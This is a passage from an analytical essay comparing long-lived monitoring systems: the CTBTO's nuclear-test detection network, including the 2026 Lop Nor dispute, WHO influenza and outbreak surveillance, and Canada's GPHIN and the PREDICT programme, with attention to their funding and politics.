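The network exists anyway because the treaty requires the monitoring system to be operational on the day the treaty enters into force. The countries that signed had to build it in advance and have to keep it running until then. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and CTBTO certified the network's first station, the Norwegian array, the following year.

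The system uses four technologies. These are the station numbers at the end of 2025, from CTBTO:

| Technology | What it detects | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves in the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |

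Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations can locate an explosion, but a large chemical explosion produces the same kinds of waves. Radioactive material proves that an explosion was nuclear. An underground test may release very little of it, and xenon and other noble gases are the most likely to escape because they do not react with the rock. Forty of the radionuclide stations are meant to have equipment to detect these gases, and 26 had certified equipment at the end of 2025.

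### How to tell an explosion from an earthquake

Earthquakes vastly outnumber nuclear tests, so most of the work of detecting tests is ruling out earthquakes. In 1958 the experts had one method for telling the two apart. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground at some stations should first move down. The method proved very unreliable because background noise often hides the first movement.

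Depth and location are more useful. Nobody can drill 30 kilometres down to bury a bomb, so a deeper event must be an earthquake. An explosion far out at sea would also produce a distinctive underwater sound. One analysis that Richards and Zavales cite found that depth or an offshore location identified 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 and above as earthquakes.

Seismologists sorted the remaining 10% by comparing body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with surface waves, which travel along its surface. Explosions produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes with equally strong body waves. In Nevada, the earthquakes' surface waves were more than six times as large on average. Researchers worked this out in the early 1960s, too late to influence the 1963 treaty.

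Very small events produce surface waves too weak to measure, so analysts compare two kinds of body wave instead. P waves squeeze and stretch the rock, like sound, and S waves shake it from side to side. A strong P wave with a weak S wave suggests an explosion, but some earthquakes look the same, especially if only one station has a good recording.

### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion, the energy it releases, from its body-wave magnitude:

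mb = a + b × log10(Y)

Here mb is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constants a and b depend on the test site, because hard rock transmits more of the energy and waves fade faster in some regions than in others. Richards and Zavales give a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the main part of the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, and a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for Nevada.

The difference between test sites could have had large political consequences. In 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted that limit but not the American terms for inspections. American experts thought it took an explosion of about 20 kilotons to produce that magnitude. It actually took about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at Semipalatinsk, so the treaty would have limited Soviet tests to a quarter of the yield allowed for American ones, without either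 side knowing it.

The same formula converts the present network's detection threshold into a magnitude. The threshold is the smallest event that a monitoring system can reliably notice and identify. In a statement on 6 February 2026, CTBTO (2026) put it at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. For 500 tonnes, Y is 0.5 and its logarithm is −0.30. The Semipalatinsk constants give a magnitude of 4.45 − 0.75 × 0.30, or about 4.2, and the Nevada constants give about 3.7.

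The same formula can estimate yield from magnitude. For an event of magnitude 2.75 at Semipalatinsk, the logarithm of the yield is (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75, or −2.27, so the yield is about 0.0054 kilotons, or 5 tonnes. The Nevada constants give about 36 tonnes. Both results are rough because seismologists derived the constants from much larger explosions.

### The dispute over Lop Nor

In 2026 the United States and China argued about an event of magnitude 2.75. On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by decoupling. This was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026).

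Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded the event 720 kilometres away at Lop Nor, China's old test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The station is part of the test-ban network (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026), so the American case rested at least partly on data that other signatories could examine.

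China called the accusation groundless and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

The CTBTO cannot settle such an argument because its member states make the final judgment. Ringdal and colleagues contrast this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose own secretariat assesses possible violations. Each CTBTO member government therefore needs its own experts. NORSAR fills this role for Norway and gives the government more detailed assessments than the CTBTO's staff have a mandate to provide. The arrangement has worked well for large explosions. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, and nobody seriously disputed that they were nuclear.

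The organisation's two statements about Lop Nor were consistent but easy to misread. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, said that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February he said that it had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below 500 tonnes, and nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. The coordinates he gave are about 60 kilometres apart, which fits poorly with a single explosion, although estimated locations for such weak events can be far off.

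Outside experts were also cautious. NORSAR found a signal with strong P waves and weak S waves, as an explosion would produce. But its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR (2026) that the signal was weak and came from a single station, and that a natural event was still possible. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the think tank CSIS, found no indicators of a test on that date.

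The yield formula cannot distinguish a nuclear test from a small earthquake either. China tested in granite and other rock at Lop Nor, so the Semipalatinsk constants are probably the better guide, and they imply a yield of about 5 tonnes. A nuclear test that small would be of limited use to weapon designers. But Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies which found that a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent yield 20 to 40 times. A fully decoupled test of 110 to 220 tonnes would then look like a 5-tonne explosion, so the American accusation is physically possible.

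An on-site inspection could look for radioactive traces and other physical evidence. The CTBTO cannot send inspectors until the treaty is in force, which requires ratification by both the country making this accusation and the country denying it. Meanwhile, the United States is working on the instruments. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions (Singh 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*). The response was much the same in 1959, when Latter had just described the problem.

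### Who pays for the network

CTBTO's 2025 budget was $81.5 million plus €57.8 million, which the organisation counts as $139.3 million by treating one euro as one dollar. Late payment by many states is a more immediate problem than the frozen total. By the end of 2025 the organisation had collected 84.3% of that year's dollar contributions, compared with 95.4% a year earlier, and the share of euro contributions collected fell by a similar amount. Only 104 of the 187 signatories had paid in full. If the contributions due were about equal to the budget, roughly $22 million was missing.

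Besides salaries, CTBTO has to pay for the upkeep of its stations, many of which are in remote places. In 2025 more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support. CTBTO has kept major equipment running longer than planned and warns that this cannot continue. States have helped by giving up $12.4 million of an earlier surplus, most of it for maintaining the stations, but a one-off surplus is a poor way to pay for equipment that will wear out again.

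The network also benefits other users every year. Tsunami warning centres receive its data, and in 2025 CTBTO signed agreements to supply Cuba and Peru. Its radionuclide stations tracked the release from the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, and scientists use its recordings to study whale migration and help predict monsoon rains. These uses give countries with no interest in nuclear weapons a reason to host a station, though none of them would justify the whole network on its own.

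The United States is the largest contributor, and critics in Congress have long complained that it pays too much towards a treaty it has not ratified. In 2001 the Bush administration stopped paying for preparations for on-site inspections, and later that decade the country fell behind on its contributions. In 2017 two Republican members of Congress, Tom Cotton and Joe Wilson, proposed a bill to cut off American funds for the organisation, except those for the International Monitoring System.

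## Why does disease surveillance last while its funding rises and falls?

WHO's influenza network has run since 1952, largely because vaccine makers need its results twice a year. The wider system for reporting outbreaks of any disease is less securely funded. Its rules are permanent, but governments pay for much of the work only after an epidemic begins and lose interest once it has passed.

### Choosing a vaccine twice a year

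Influenza viruses change constantly, so a vaccine that protected people well one winter may protect them poorly the next. Somebody has to find out which strains are spreading and choose the ones the next vaccine should target. The network does this on a fixed timetable. It took the name Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS) in 2011, according to WHO's *Global Influenza Programme*.

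National influenza centres, laboratories that governments designate and mostly pay for, test samples that clinics take from patients with flu symptoms. They send a selection, including anything unusual, to WHO's seven collaborating centres, where scientists sequence the viruses' genes and check whether antibodies against recent strains still recognise them. Experts meet in February to recommend vaccine strains for the next northern winter, and in September for the next southern one. Manufacturers need about six months to produce the vaccine, so the experts cannot wait for clearer evidence.

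WHO keeps to its deadline for recommending flu vaccine strains even during other health emergencies. It announced its recommendation for the following winter on 28 February 2020, as Covid-19 spread around the world, according to WHO's *Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS)*.

Demand for vaccines cannot explain why the network began, since few people were vaccinated against flu in 1952. Monto (2018), in *Reflections on The Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS)*, traces international concern about influenza mainly to its pandemics, which people recognised long before anyone identified the virus. The network also grew slowly, from 36 laboratories in the early 1960s to 62 by the early 1970s and 143 national centres more recently, according to Gavi's *Fighting the flu*. Demand for vaccines better explains how the network survived the four decades between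 the pandemics of 1968 and 2009, when the only other pandemic, in 1977, was mild.

Low cost probably helped too. Each government pays for its own laboratory, so no single budget vote can close the network. Seasonal flu also keeps the staff in practice. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the national influenza centres became the main laboratories for testing and analysing the new virus, according to WHO. Nepal's centre was the country's first reference laboratory to test for it, in January 2020.

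The network's usefulness also gives it some protection from politics. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, but American government scientists still took part in the strain meeting the following month. American manufacturers, like those in other countries, needed the meeting's recommendation.

### How companies came to pay a share

In 2007 Indonesia refused to send samples of a deadly bird flu to WHO's network. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and it expected that its own people would not be able to afford the vaccine. The refusal exposed a weakness in the network, which depended on poor countries giving away samples that companies in rich countries turned into vaccines.

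WHO's members took four years to negotiate a settlement, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. Countries agreed to share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. Companies that receive the viruses must commit in advance to help in a pandemic, for example by donating some of the vaccine they make or selling it at affordable prices.

The companies also pay every year. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework Partnership Contribution High-level Implementation Plan III* cites section 6.14.3 of the Framework, which sets an annual contribution from makers of influenza vaccines, tests and drugs that use GISRS. The total is supposed to equal half the network's running costs, which WHO estimated at $56.5 million for 2010. The companies together therefore owe about $28 million a year, divided mainly by their sales of influenza products. Flu vaccines bring in several billion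 dollars a year, so the charge is well under 1% of revenue.

WHO uses most of this money to strengthen surveillance and preparation in countries with weak health systems, and keeps a share in reserve for the next pandemic. The money does not replace what governments spend on their own laboratories. In *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat*, Huvos calls the Framework the only functioning global system of its kind in public health. She is not neutral, because she runs it, but it has now lasted 15 years.

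The companies had good reason to accept, since they could not make the product without the network and the charge was small compared with the cost of losing access to samples. The network's leverage may be weakening because a company can now design a vaccine from a published genetic sequence without receiving the virus. The Framework's rules on sharing benefits cover physical samples, and its members have argued for years about whether to extend them to sequences.

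### From three diseases to any unusual event

Other diseases have no equivalent of the flu vaccine, so the general alert system relies on governments to report outbreaks. For most of the twentieth century they had to report very few diseases, and by 1981 WHO's International Health Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

SARS, a new and often fatal pneumonia, was not on that list. It appeared in southern China in November 2002, and rumours of it reached WHO before the Chinese government first officially reported it in February 2003. The Regulations had not required China to report it sooner. The disease infected about 8,000 people in some 30 countries and territories and killed 774.

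Governments have often had a financial motive not to report outbreaks. In 1994, India reported an outbreak of plague that killed fewer than 100 people. Other countries cancelled flights and stopped buying Indian goods, at an estimated cost to India of nearly $2 billion.

WHO's members rewrote the Regulations in 2005, and the new version took effect in 2007. Instead of relying on a short list of diseases, officials now assess any worrying event with a decision instrument, which consists of four questions:

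- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. It must also report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza, without going through the questions. A government can apply the test with very little information. For example, a cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause is both serious and unusual, so a government would have to report it even without evidence that it could spread.

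### Unofficial reports

The 2005 Regulations also allow WHO to act on information from other sources, such as newspapers, doctors and laboratories abroad. WHO asks the government concerned whether a report is true, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government refuses WHO's offer to work together, WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

Unofficial sources now provide much of WHO's early information, so a government that stays silent about an outbreak risks letting somebody else report it first. MEAWW's *How did China and WHO fail to control Covid-19?* reports that the independent panel investigating the response to Covid-19 had heard that a growing majority of alerts reached WHO through news or social media.

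But WHO cannot enter a country without permission or make a government hand over its data, and a country that reports honestly can still suffer for it. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly announced that they had found the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Those bans give the next government in this position a reason to delay reporting.

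### Declaring an international emergency

WHO's director-general decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern, normally after consulting a committee of outside experts. The International Health Regulations define such an emergency as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response.

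This rule leaves far more to judgment than the 1% threshold for asteroids, because no number of cases or deaths triggers a declaration. In the 2018–20 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the committee advised against a declaration three times before supporting one in July 2019. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) compared six Ebola outbreaks and found that this one had the longest delay between detection and declaration. West Africa's epidemic of 2014–16, the largest on record, had the second longest.

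Some specialists doubt that an emergency declaration is the right thing to wait for. WHO declared mpox an emergency in 2022 and again in 2024. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports the criticism that a declaration marks a failure to act earlier. This criticism is partly fair, because by definition a disease declared an emergency is already a danger to other countries. An asteroid warning, by contrast, can come years before any damage.

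### The first weeks of Covid-19

Covid-19 tested detection, reporting and response in quick succession. Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021) summarises part of the independent panel's chronology, and other dates are also well established:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Health officials in Wuhan send hospitals urgent notices about unexplained pneumonia, which leak online |
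| 31 December | WHO's office in China finds a statement on a Wuhan city website, and other WHO staff see a report on ProMED, a service that circulates news of outbreaks |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify the reports |
| 3 January | China confirms 44 cases |
| 5 January | WHO alerts other governments |
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
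| 21 January | WHO says there is evidence of the virus passing between people |
| 22–23 January | The emergency committee meets and is divided |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |

Detection was far from perfect, but it worked better than in 2002. Doctors in Wuhan noticed the cluster within weeks of the first known cases. WHO learned of it the day after the internal notices went out, though from a public website and ProMED rather than an official notification. After SARS, China had built an electronic system for hospitals to report infectious diseases directly to the national authorities, but local officials did not use it promptly for these cases because they were unwilling to pass on bad news.

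WHO then took thirty days to declare an emergency. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response judged this too slow in *COVID-19*, published in May 2021, and blamed the procedure as well as the people. Informal data moved quickly, but the official process waited for confirmation from governments. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the panel's description of "two worlds operating at very different speeds". The panel wanted faster alert rules that took account of how quickly different kinds of disease spread.

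The last delay was the most damaging. Another 41 days passed between the emergency declaration and 11 March, and many governments did little in that time. The panel called February 2020 a lost month. WHO could probably have declared the emergency eight days earlier, on 22 January, but that would have made little difference to governments that then ignored the declaration for five weeks. Many of them reacted when they heard the word "pandemic", which had no legal meaning under the Regulations at the time.

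According to WHO (2025), amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect on 19 September 2025 and added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies when a disease is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The United States had rejected the amendments that July.

### Panic and neglect in figures

Health officials often describe their funding as a cycle of panic and neglect, and spending figures partly support this. In 2005 and 2006, soon after SARS and while a deadly bird flu was spreading in Asia, the US Congress approved about $6.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza. By the early 2010s, funding was falling. WHO had just cut its budget for outbreaks and crises from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15 when Ebola reached West Africa's cities.

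Congress responded to the West African Ebola epidemic with $5.4 billion in December 2014, including about $600 million for CDC to help other countries detect outbreaks over the next five years. In early 2018, with the money running out, CDC was preparing to scale back this work in 39 of 49 countries. Congress then increased the agency's regular budget for global health security, which prevented some of the cuts.

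In 2019, the year before the Covid-19 pandemic, donors spent $374 million on preparing poorer countries for pandemics, less than 1% of all health aid, according to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. The centre estimates that total health aid reached about $80 billion in 2021 and fell to about $39 billion in 2025, lower than before the pandemic.

These totals overstate the neglect. Most emergency money pays for treatment, vaccines and protective equipment, and governments are right to stop buying these when an epidemic ends. WHO's halved budget also covered both preparation and responses to particular crises. The CDC programme is better evidence of neglect because its funding had an end date even though it paid for people and laboratories meant to find the next outbreak.

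Each cycle also leaves new rules, programmes or funds behind. SARS led to the 2005 Regulations. After the West African epidemic, WHO created an emergencies programme and a contingency fund that can release money within a day. Covid-19 led to the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, which helps poorer countries pay for surveillance, laboratories and health workers. *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the fund awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026. When the World Bank and WHO made the case for the fund in 2022, they estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad. Even if the fund awarded the February 2026 amount every year, it would cover less than 5% of that gap.

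Political interest in pandemic preparedness has predictably faded. Barely three years after the Covid-19 emergency ended, many world leaders had little appetite for it (Cullinan, 2026, *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*). In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness with only three votes against (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*), but such declarations do not oblige anyone to pay.

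### Ebola in 2026

An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has since shown how the system performs when its budget is falling. WHO first heard of a suspected outbreak on 5 May 2026, and the authorities announced it on 15 May, after laboratory tests. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths. Think Global Health calculated that the West African epidemic was a fifth of that size when health officials announced it in 2014.

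Two days after the announcement, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international emergency. No director-general had done so before without first convening the committee, according to WHO (2026). The committee met two days later and agreed with him. In 2014, the declaration had come months after the outbreak was confirmed, and in 2018–19 it had taken almost a year.

A fast declaration could not make up for the weeks when the outbreak went undetected. By 17 November, 11,613 cases had been confirmed and 5,678 of these patients had died, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Only the West African Ebola epidemic was larger. In the three weeks before that date, well over half of the deaths occurred outside treatment centres, a sign that health workers were still finding many patients too late or not at all.

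Aid cuts are an obvious possible cause. ISGlobal (2026) compares the outbreak with one in 2012, in the same country and caused by the same rare species of the virus. Health workers confirmed the 2012 outbreak within days, and it ended after 59 cases and 34 deaths. ISGlobal attributes the difference to withdrawn aid.

One comparison cannot establish that funding cuts delayed detection. Michigan Public's *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports that the standard field tests for Ebola are not designed for the species in this outbreak, and that samples had to travel more than 600 miles to a laboratory in Kinshasa. There was also fighting in the area, and miners and displaced people were constantly moving. Think Global Health considers it most likely that long-standing gaps and too little money for surveillance both contributed. These explanations overlap,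 because more money might have put a suitable test closer to the patients.

Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026) assembled a timeline of informal reports of Ebola-like illness from before the declaration. Unofficial information had also arrived first in Wuhan. But a report of fever and bleeding in a remote district is of limited use until somebody can get there and test for the right virus.

Africa's disease control agency said on 28 May that early pledges from donors had also dropped, from $500 million to $290 million in a week.

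### WHO's finances after the American withdrawal

The United States was WHO's largest donor until its withdrawal took effect in January 2026. WHO had already reduced its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, according to WHO (2025). That is about 15% less than the comparable budget for 2024–25, which was just under $5 billion. News reports, such as eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*, often compare the $4.2 billion with $6.8 billion for 2024–25, but the larger figure also covers emergency operations and other special items that the $4.2 billion leaves out.

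In May 2026 WHO was still nearly $1 billion short of even its smaller two-year budget, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* (2026). Its workforce had dropped by almost 10% in 2025, to 8,569 people, and contributions to its contingency fund for emergencies had fallen by more than 30%. At a WHO executive board meeting that month, the British representatives said they were concerned that the emergency programme was underfunded.

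WHO's deeper problem is that it relies mostly on voluntary money, which donors usually earmark. CTBTO runs mainly on compulsory assessed contributions, but these made up only 13% of WHO's revenue in 2024–25. Of the $2.5 billion in voluntary money that supported WHO's programme budget in 2025, only 8% was flexible or earmarked just for a broad theme. Many donors choose to pay for campaigns against a single disease, but few volunteer to pay for staff who read outbreak reports every morning.

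WHO's members have been trying to fix this since before the American withdrawal. In 2022 they agreed to raise assessed contributions in steps until they cover half of the core budget by 2030–31, and in May 2025 they approved the second increase of 20%. That brings in about $90 million a year, which is useful but small compared with the shortfall. Unpaid contributions also reached $184 million. The United States accounted for three quarters of what was missing for 2025, but another 46 countries had not paid that year's contributions in full.

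No donor has yet replaced American funding for WHO. China is now the largest assessed contributor, but its voluntary donations were still low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 China promised another $500 million over five years. *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026) reports that seventeen months later there was no record of any specific payment. WHO has moved some of its surveillance work to Germany, but *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the German government plans to cut spending on global health and crisis preparedness in 2027. Tedros, however, said in September 2026 that WHO was not in crisis and would not face a new round of cuts, according to RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026).

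### A pandemic treaty without its annex

On 20 May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preparing for pandemics and sharing vaccines and other supplies. No country can ratify it until members agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits that come from them, as EU Reporter's *‘Last piece of the puzzle’ in the WHO pandemic agreement delayed* (2026) explains. Members missed their May 2026 deadline, and after another round of talks in November they were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

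The annex would extend the influenza bargain to other diseases. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO in a pandemic, donating at least half of that amount.

Negotiators have found it hard to agree on what the annex should cover. In September they were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part, how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential, and whether to leave out influenza, which already has its own Framework (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

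The influenza negotiators had an easier task because they were repairing a network that had worked for decades and that a known group of companies depended on every season. For a disease that has not appeared yet, nobody knows which companies will need the samples or what the product will be worth, so it is harder to ask anyone to pay in advance.

### Wastewater and arriving travellers

Some newer methods detect infections without relying on reports from doctors or officials. Since 2021 the CDC has collected nasal swabs from volunteers arriving on international flights at several large American airports, and it later added wastewater from aircraft. In its first months the programme detected two new forms of Omicron, one seven days and the other 43 days before anyone else reported them in the United States. Passengers carry infections from countries that do little testing and from countries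 whose governments would prefer not to announce an outbreak.

A single sewage sample from a treatment plant can represent hundreds of thousands of residents, because infected people often shed traces of an infection whether or not they feel ill. The sample can't show who is infected, and a virus has to be fairly common before it shows up. The CDC started a national wastewater monitoring programme in September 2020 and paid for it mostly with emergency Covid-19 money. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the programme's budget from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

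## What do lasting monitors share that failed ones lacked?

A popular explanation of why monitors come and go is that a disaster draws attention and government money, and then both fade. This fits some disease surveillance, including the proposed cut to American wastewater monitoring, but not asteroid tracking or the nuclear test network. Failures elsewhere suggest that monitors are also at risk when the agency in charge loses interest in their results.

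### How political scientists explain sudden action

John Kingdon, who studied American health and transport policy, used the term "focusing event" for a crisis, a symbol or a policymaker's personal experience that draws attention to a problem. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, argues for keeping only the crises and disasters. By his definition, a potential focusing event is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. (Covid-19 is a doubtful case, since it spread over weeks and affected almost everyone.)

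Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell how much one mattered until later. In his own work, he looked for effects over the two years after an event. He also warns that an event doesn't guarantee a change in policy. It can help break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but not by itself.

The Chelyabinsk explosion of 2013 meets every part of this definition, yet it had little effect on the asteroid budget.

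Kingdon's full theory requires more than an event. He described three largely independent streams: problems that worry people, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics. A window for change opens briefly when somebody can join all three. This fits the origins of the monitors quite well. In 2010, a report on what larger asteroid surveys could achieve was ready just as the White House wanted a new destination for astronauts. The Group of Scientific Experts had a tested design for a seismic network when the Cold War ended.

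But three streams are easy to find behind almost any decision after the fact. The theory is also better at explaining how a programme starts than why it still exists thirty years later. Kingdon thought that a change in an indicator, such as the unemployment rate, could open a policy window without a disaster. But somebody must already be collecting the indicator, so such a change can help an existing monitor grow but can hardly explain the first one.

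In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle in which the "alarmed discovery" of a problem brings enthusiasm for solving it. People then realise what a solution would cost and lose interest. Birkland adds that opponents of a new policy have a reason to stall after a disaster until the discussion turns to costs.

Pandemic funding often follows this pattern. In September 2025 Canada's public health agency said it would cut a tenth of its workforce as part of a "post-pandemic recalibration", according to Daily Hive's *Public Health Agency of Canada to lay off hundreds of employees* (2025). WHO's influenza network, which has steady demand from vaccine makers, does not follow the pattern. Downs himself expected institutions founded during the enthusiastic phase to almost always outlast it.

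Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones attributed long quiet periods to policy monopolies. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a policy monopoly as a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions that deal with it. A small technical programme can survive for decades under one, but it can also stay small, as asteroid tracking did from 1998 to 2010.

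In 1992 Peter Haas described epistemic communities, networks of specialists who agree on what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what policy should achieve. He argued that uncertain governments turn to these networks, so specialists who agree across borders can lead rival governments to the same solution.

Bonin, Uribe and colleagues (2020) write in *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment* that scientists kept up technical cooperation through the low points of arms control. The Group of Scientific Experts is a good example, though specialists do not always agree, as the quarrelsome Conference of Experts showed in 1958. The paper adds that in US arms-reduction treaties with Moscow, most technical work came in response to politics. Negotiators asked for the best available methods, and scientists sometimes had to improvise.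 The early preparation for the test ban was therefore unusual.

### The lasting monitors side by side

| | Asteroids | Nuclear tests | Influenza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding disaster | No mass-casualty impact in modern times | Harm from fallout, but no disaster from underground tests | The 1918 pandemic, 34 years before the network |
| Physical signal | Reflected sunlight and heat | Ground waves, sound and radioactive material | Viruses in patients' samples |
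| Hostile subject | No | Yes, since a state may hide a test | No, though a government may withhold samples |
| Second users of the data | Planetary scientists and mission planners | Tsunami centres and earth scientists | Vaccine makers |
| Fit with the host | Weak within NASA's science directorate | Strong, since the organisation exists for this purpose | Strong |
| Payer | Mainly the US government | Signatory states, through assessed contributions | Governments, plus manufacturers since 2011 |

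A lasting monitor does not need a mass-casualty disaster to prompt it, since asteroid tracking grew without one. It also does not need the cooperation of whoever it monitors, since the Pentagon paid for seismology out of hostility towards the Soviet Union.

Asteroid tracking has also survived despite fitting poorly with its host, NASA. Fit seems to matter more for growth than for survival, since Dreier found that funding came when the work served NASA's other aims and could fall when those aims changed. The three monitors also don't all share the same type of funder.

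All three lasting monitors track a physical signal and collect data that people also use for other purposes. But finding these features in three successes proves little unless the failed monitors lacked them.

### GPHIN, a funded monitor that went quiet

Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) has searched the news for signs of outbreaks since the late 1990s. Software collects about 7,000 articles a day and filters out half. Analysts, who together work in nine languages, review the rest. If an event looks serious, they can send an email alert with the article and a note on how reliable its source is. Almost 1,000 people received these alerts in late 2020, more than half of them outside Canada.

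GPHIN issued between 21 and 61 alerts a year from 2015 to 2018, then one in 2019 and one in 2020, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2021). The drop followed a procedural change that required analysts to get senior management's approval for alerts, and nobody told subscribers about the change.

The auditors date this change to 2018. *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (Bloodworth, Breton and Gully, 2021) found no formal instruction, only emails from April 2019 in which staff discussed how a coming change might work. 2019 fits the figures slightly better, because at least 21 alerts still went out in 2018.

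A shortage of money does not explain why GPHIN's alerts stopped. The network's estimated spending rose from about 2.5 million Canadian dollars in 2018–19 to 2.8 million in 2019–20. Staffing had fallen from the equivalent of about 15 full-time employees to 11 over the previous decade, which may have weakened the network, but that decline was gradual and the alerts stopped almost at once.

Bloodworth and colleagues found that management was a more likely cause. Some senior managers who directly oversaw GPHIN could not describe what the alerts were for or who received them. Some leaders also worried that readers would mistake an alert for the Canadian government's official position. That concern was reasonable, but the agency could have addressed it by labelling the alerts more clearly.

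An outside evaluation did not prevent this. In 2018 a WHO evaluation gave Canada the highest possible score for surveillance capacity and called GPHIN a foundation of early warning worldwide, but testing capacity can fail to show whether managers will let analysts use it.

It is less clear how much the missing alert mattered for Covid-19. A GPHIN analyst spotted a news report on the Wuhan pneumonia late on 30 December 2019, and Canadian officials received it in the next morning's daily report. Two other services, BlueDot and ProMED, found the outbreak the same day. Bloodworth and colleagues saw no evidence that GPHIN could have found it earlier, so an alert would have given foreign subscribers little information they could not get elsewhere.

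The more damaging failure was in assessing the risk. Canada's public health agency rated the virus's likely impact as low in four assessments in a row. It raised the rating only on 16 March 2020, when the country had 401 confirmed cases. The method was designed to measure the danger at one moment, so it did not account for the possibility of a pandemic.

### PREDICT and BioWatch

PREDICT was an American programme that looked for dangerous viruses in animals before they spread to people. The US Agency for International Development spent about $200 million on it over ten years, starting in 2009. Researchers working in about 30 countries found more than 900 new viruses and trained thousands of local staff.

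The programme's second five-year phase ended in September 2019, three months before Covid-19 became publicly known. Officials called this the planned end of the programme, while critics called it a failure to renew it. Both were right, because a programme with an end date closes unless someone renews it. The agency granted a six-month extension in April 2020, after the pandemic had begun.

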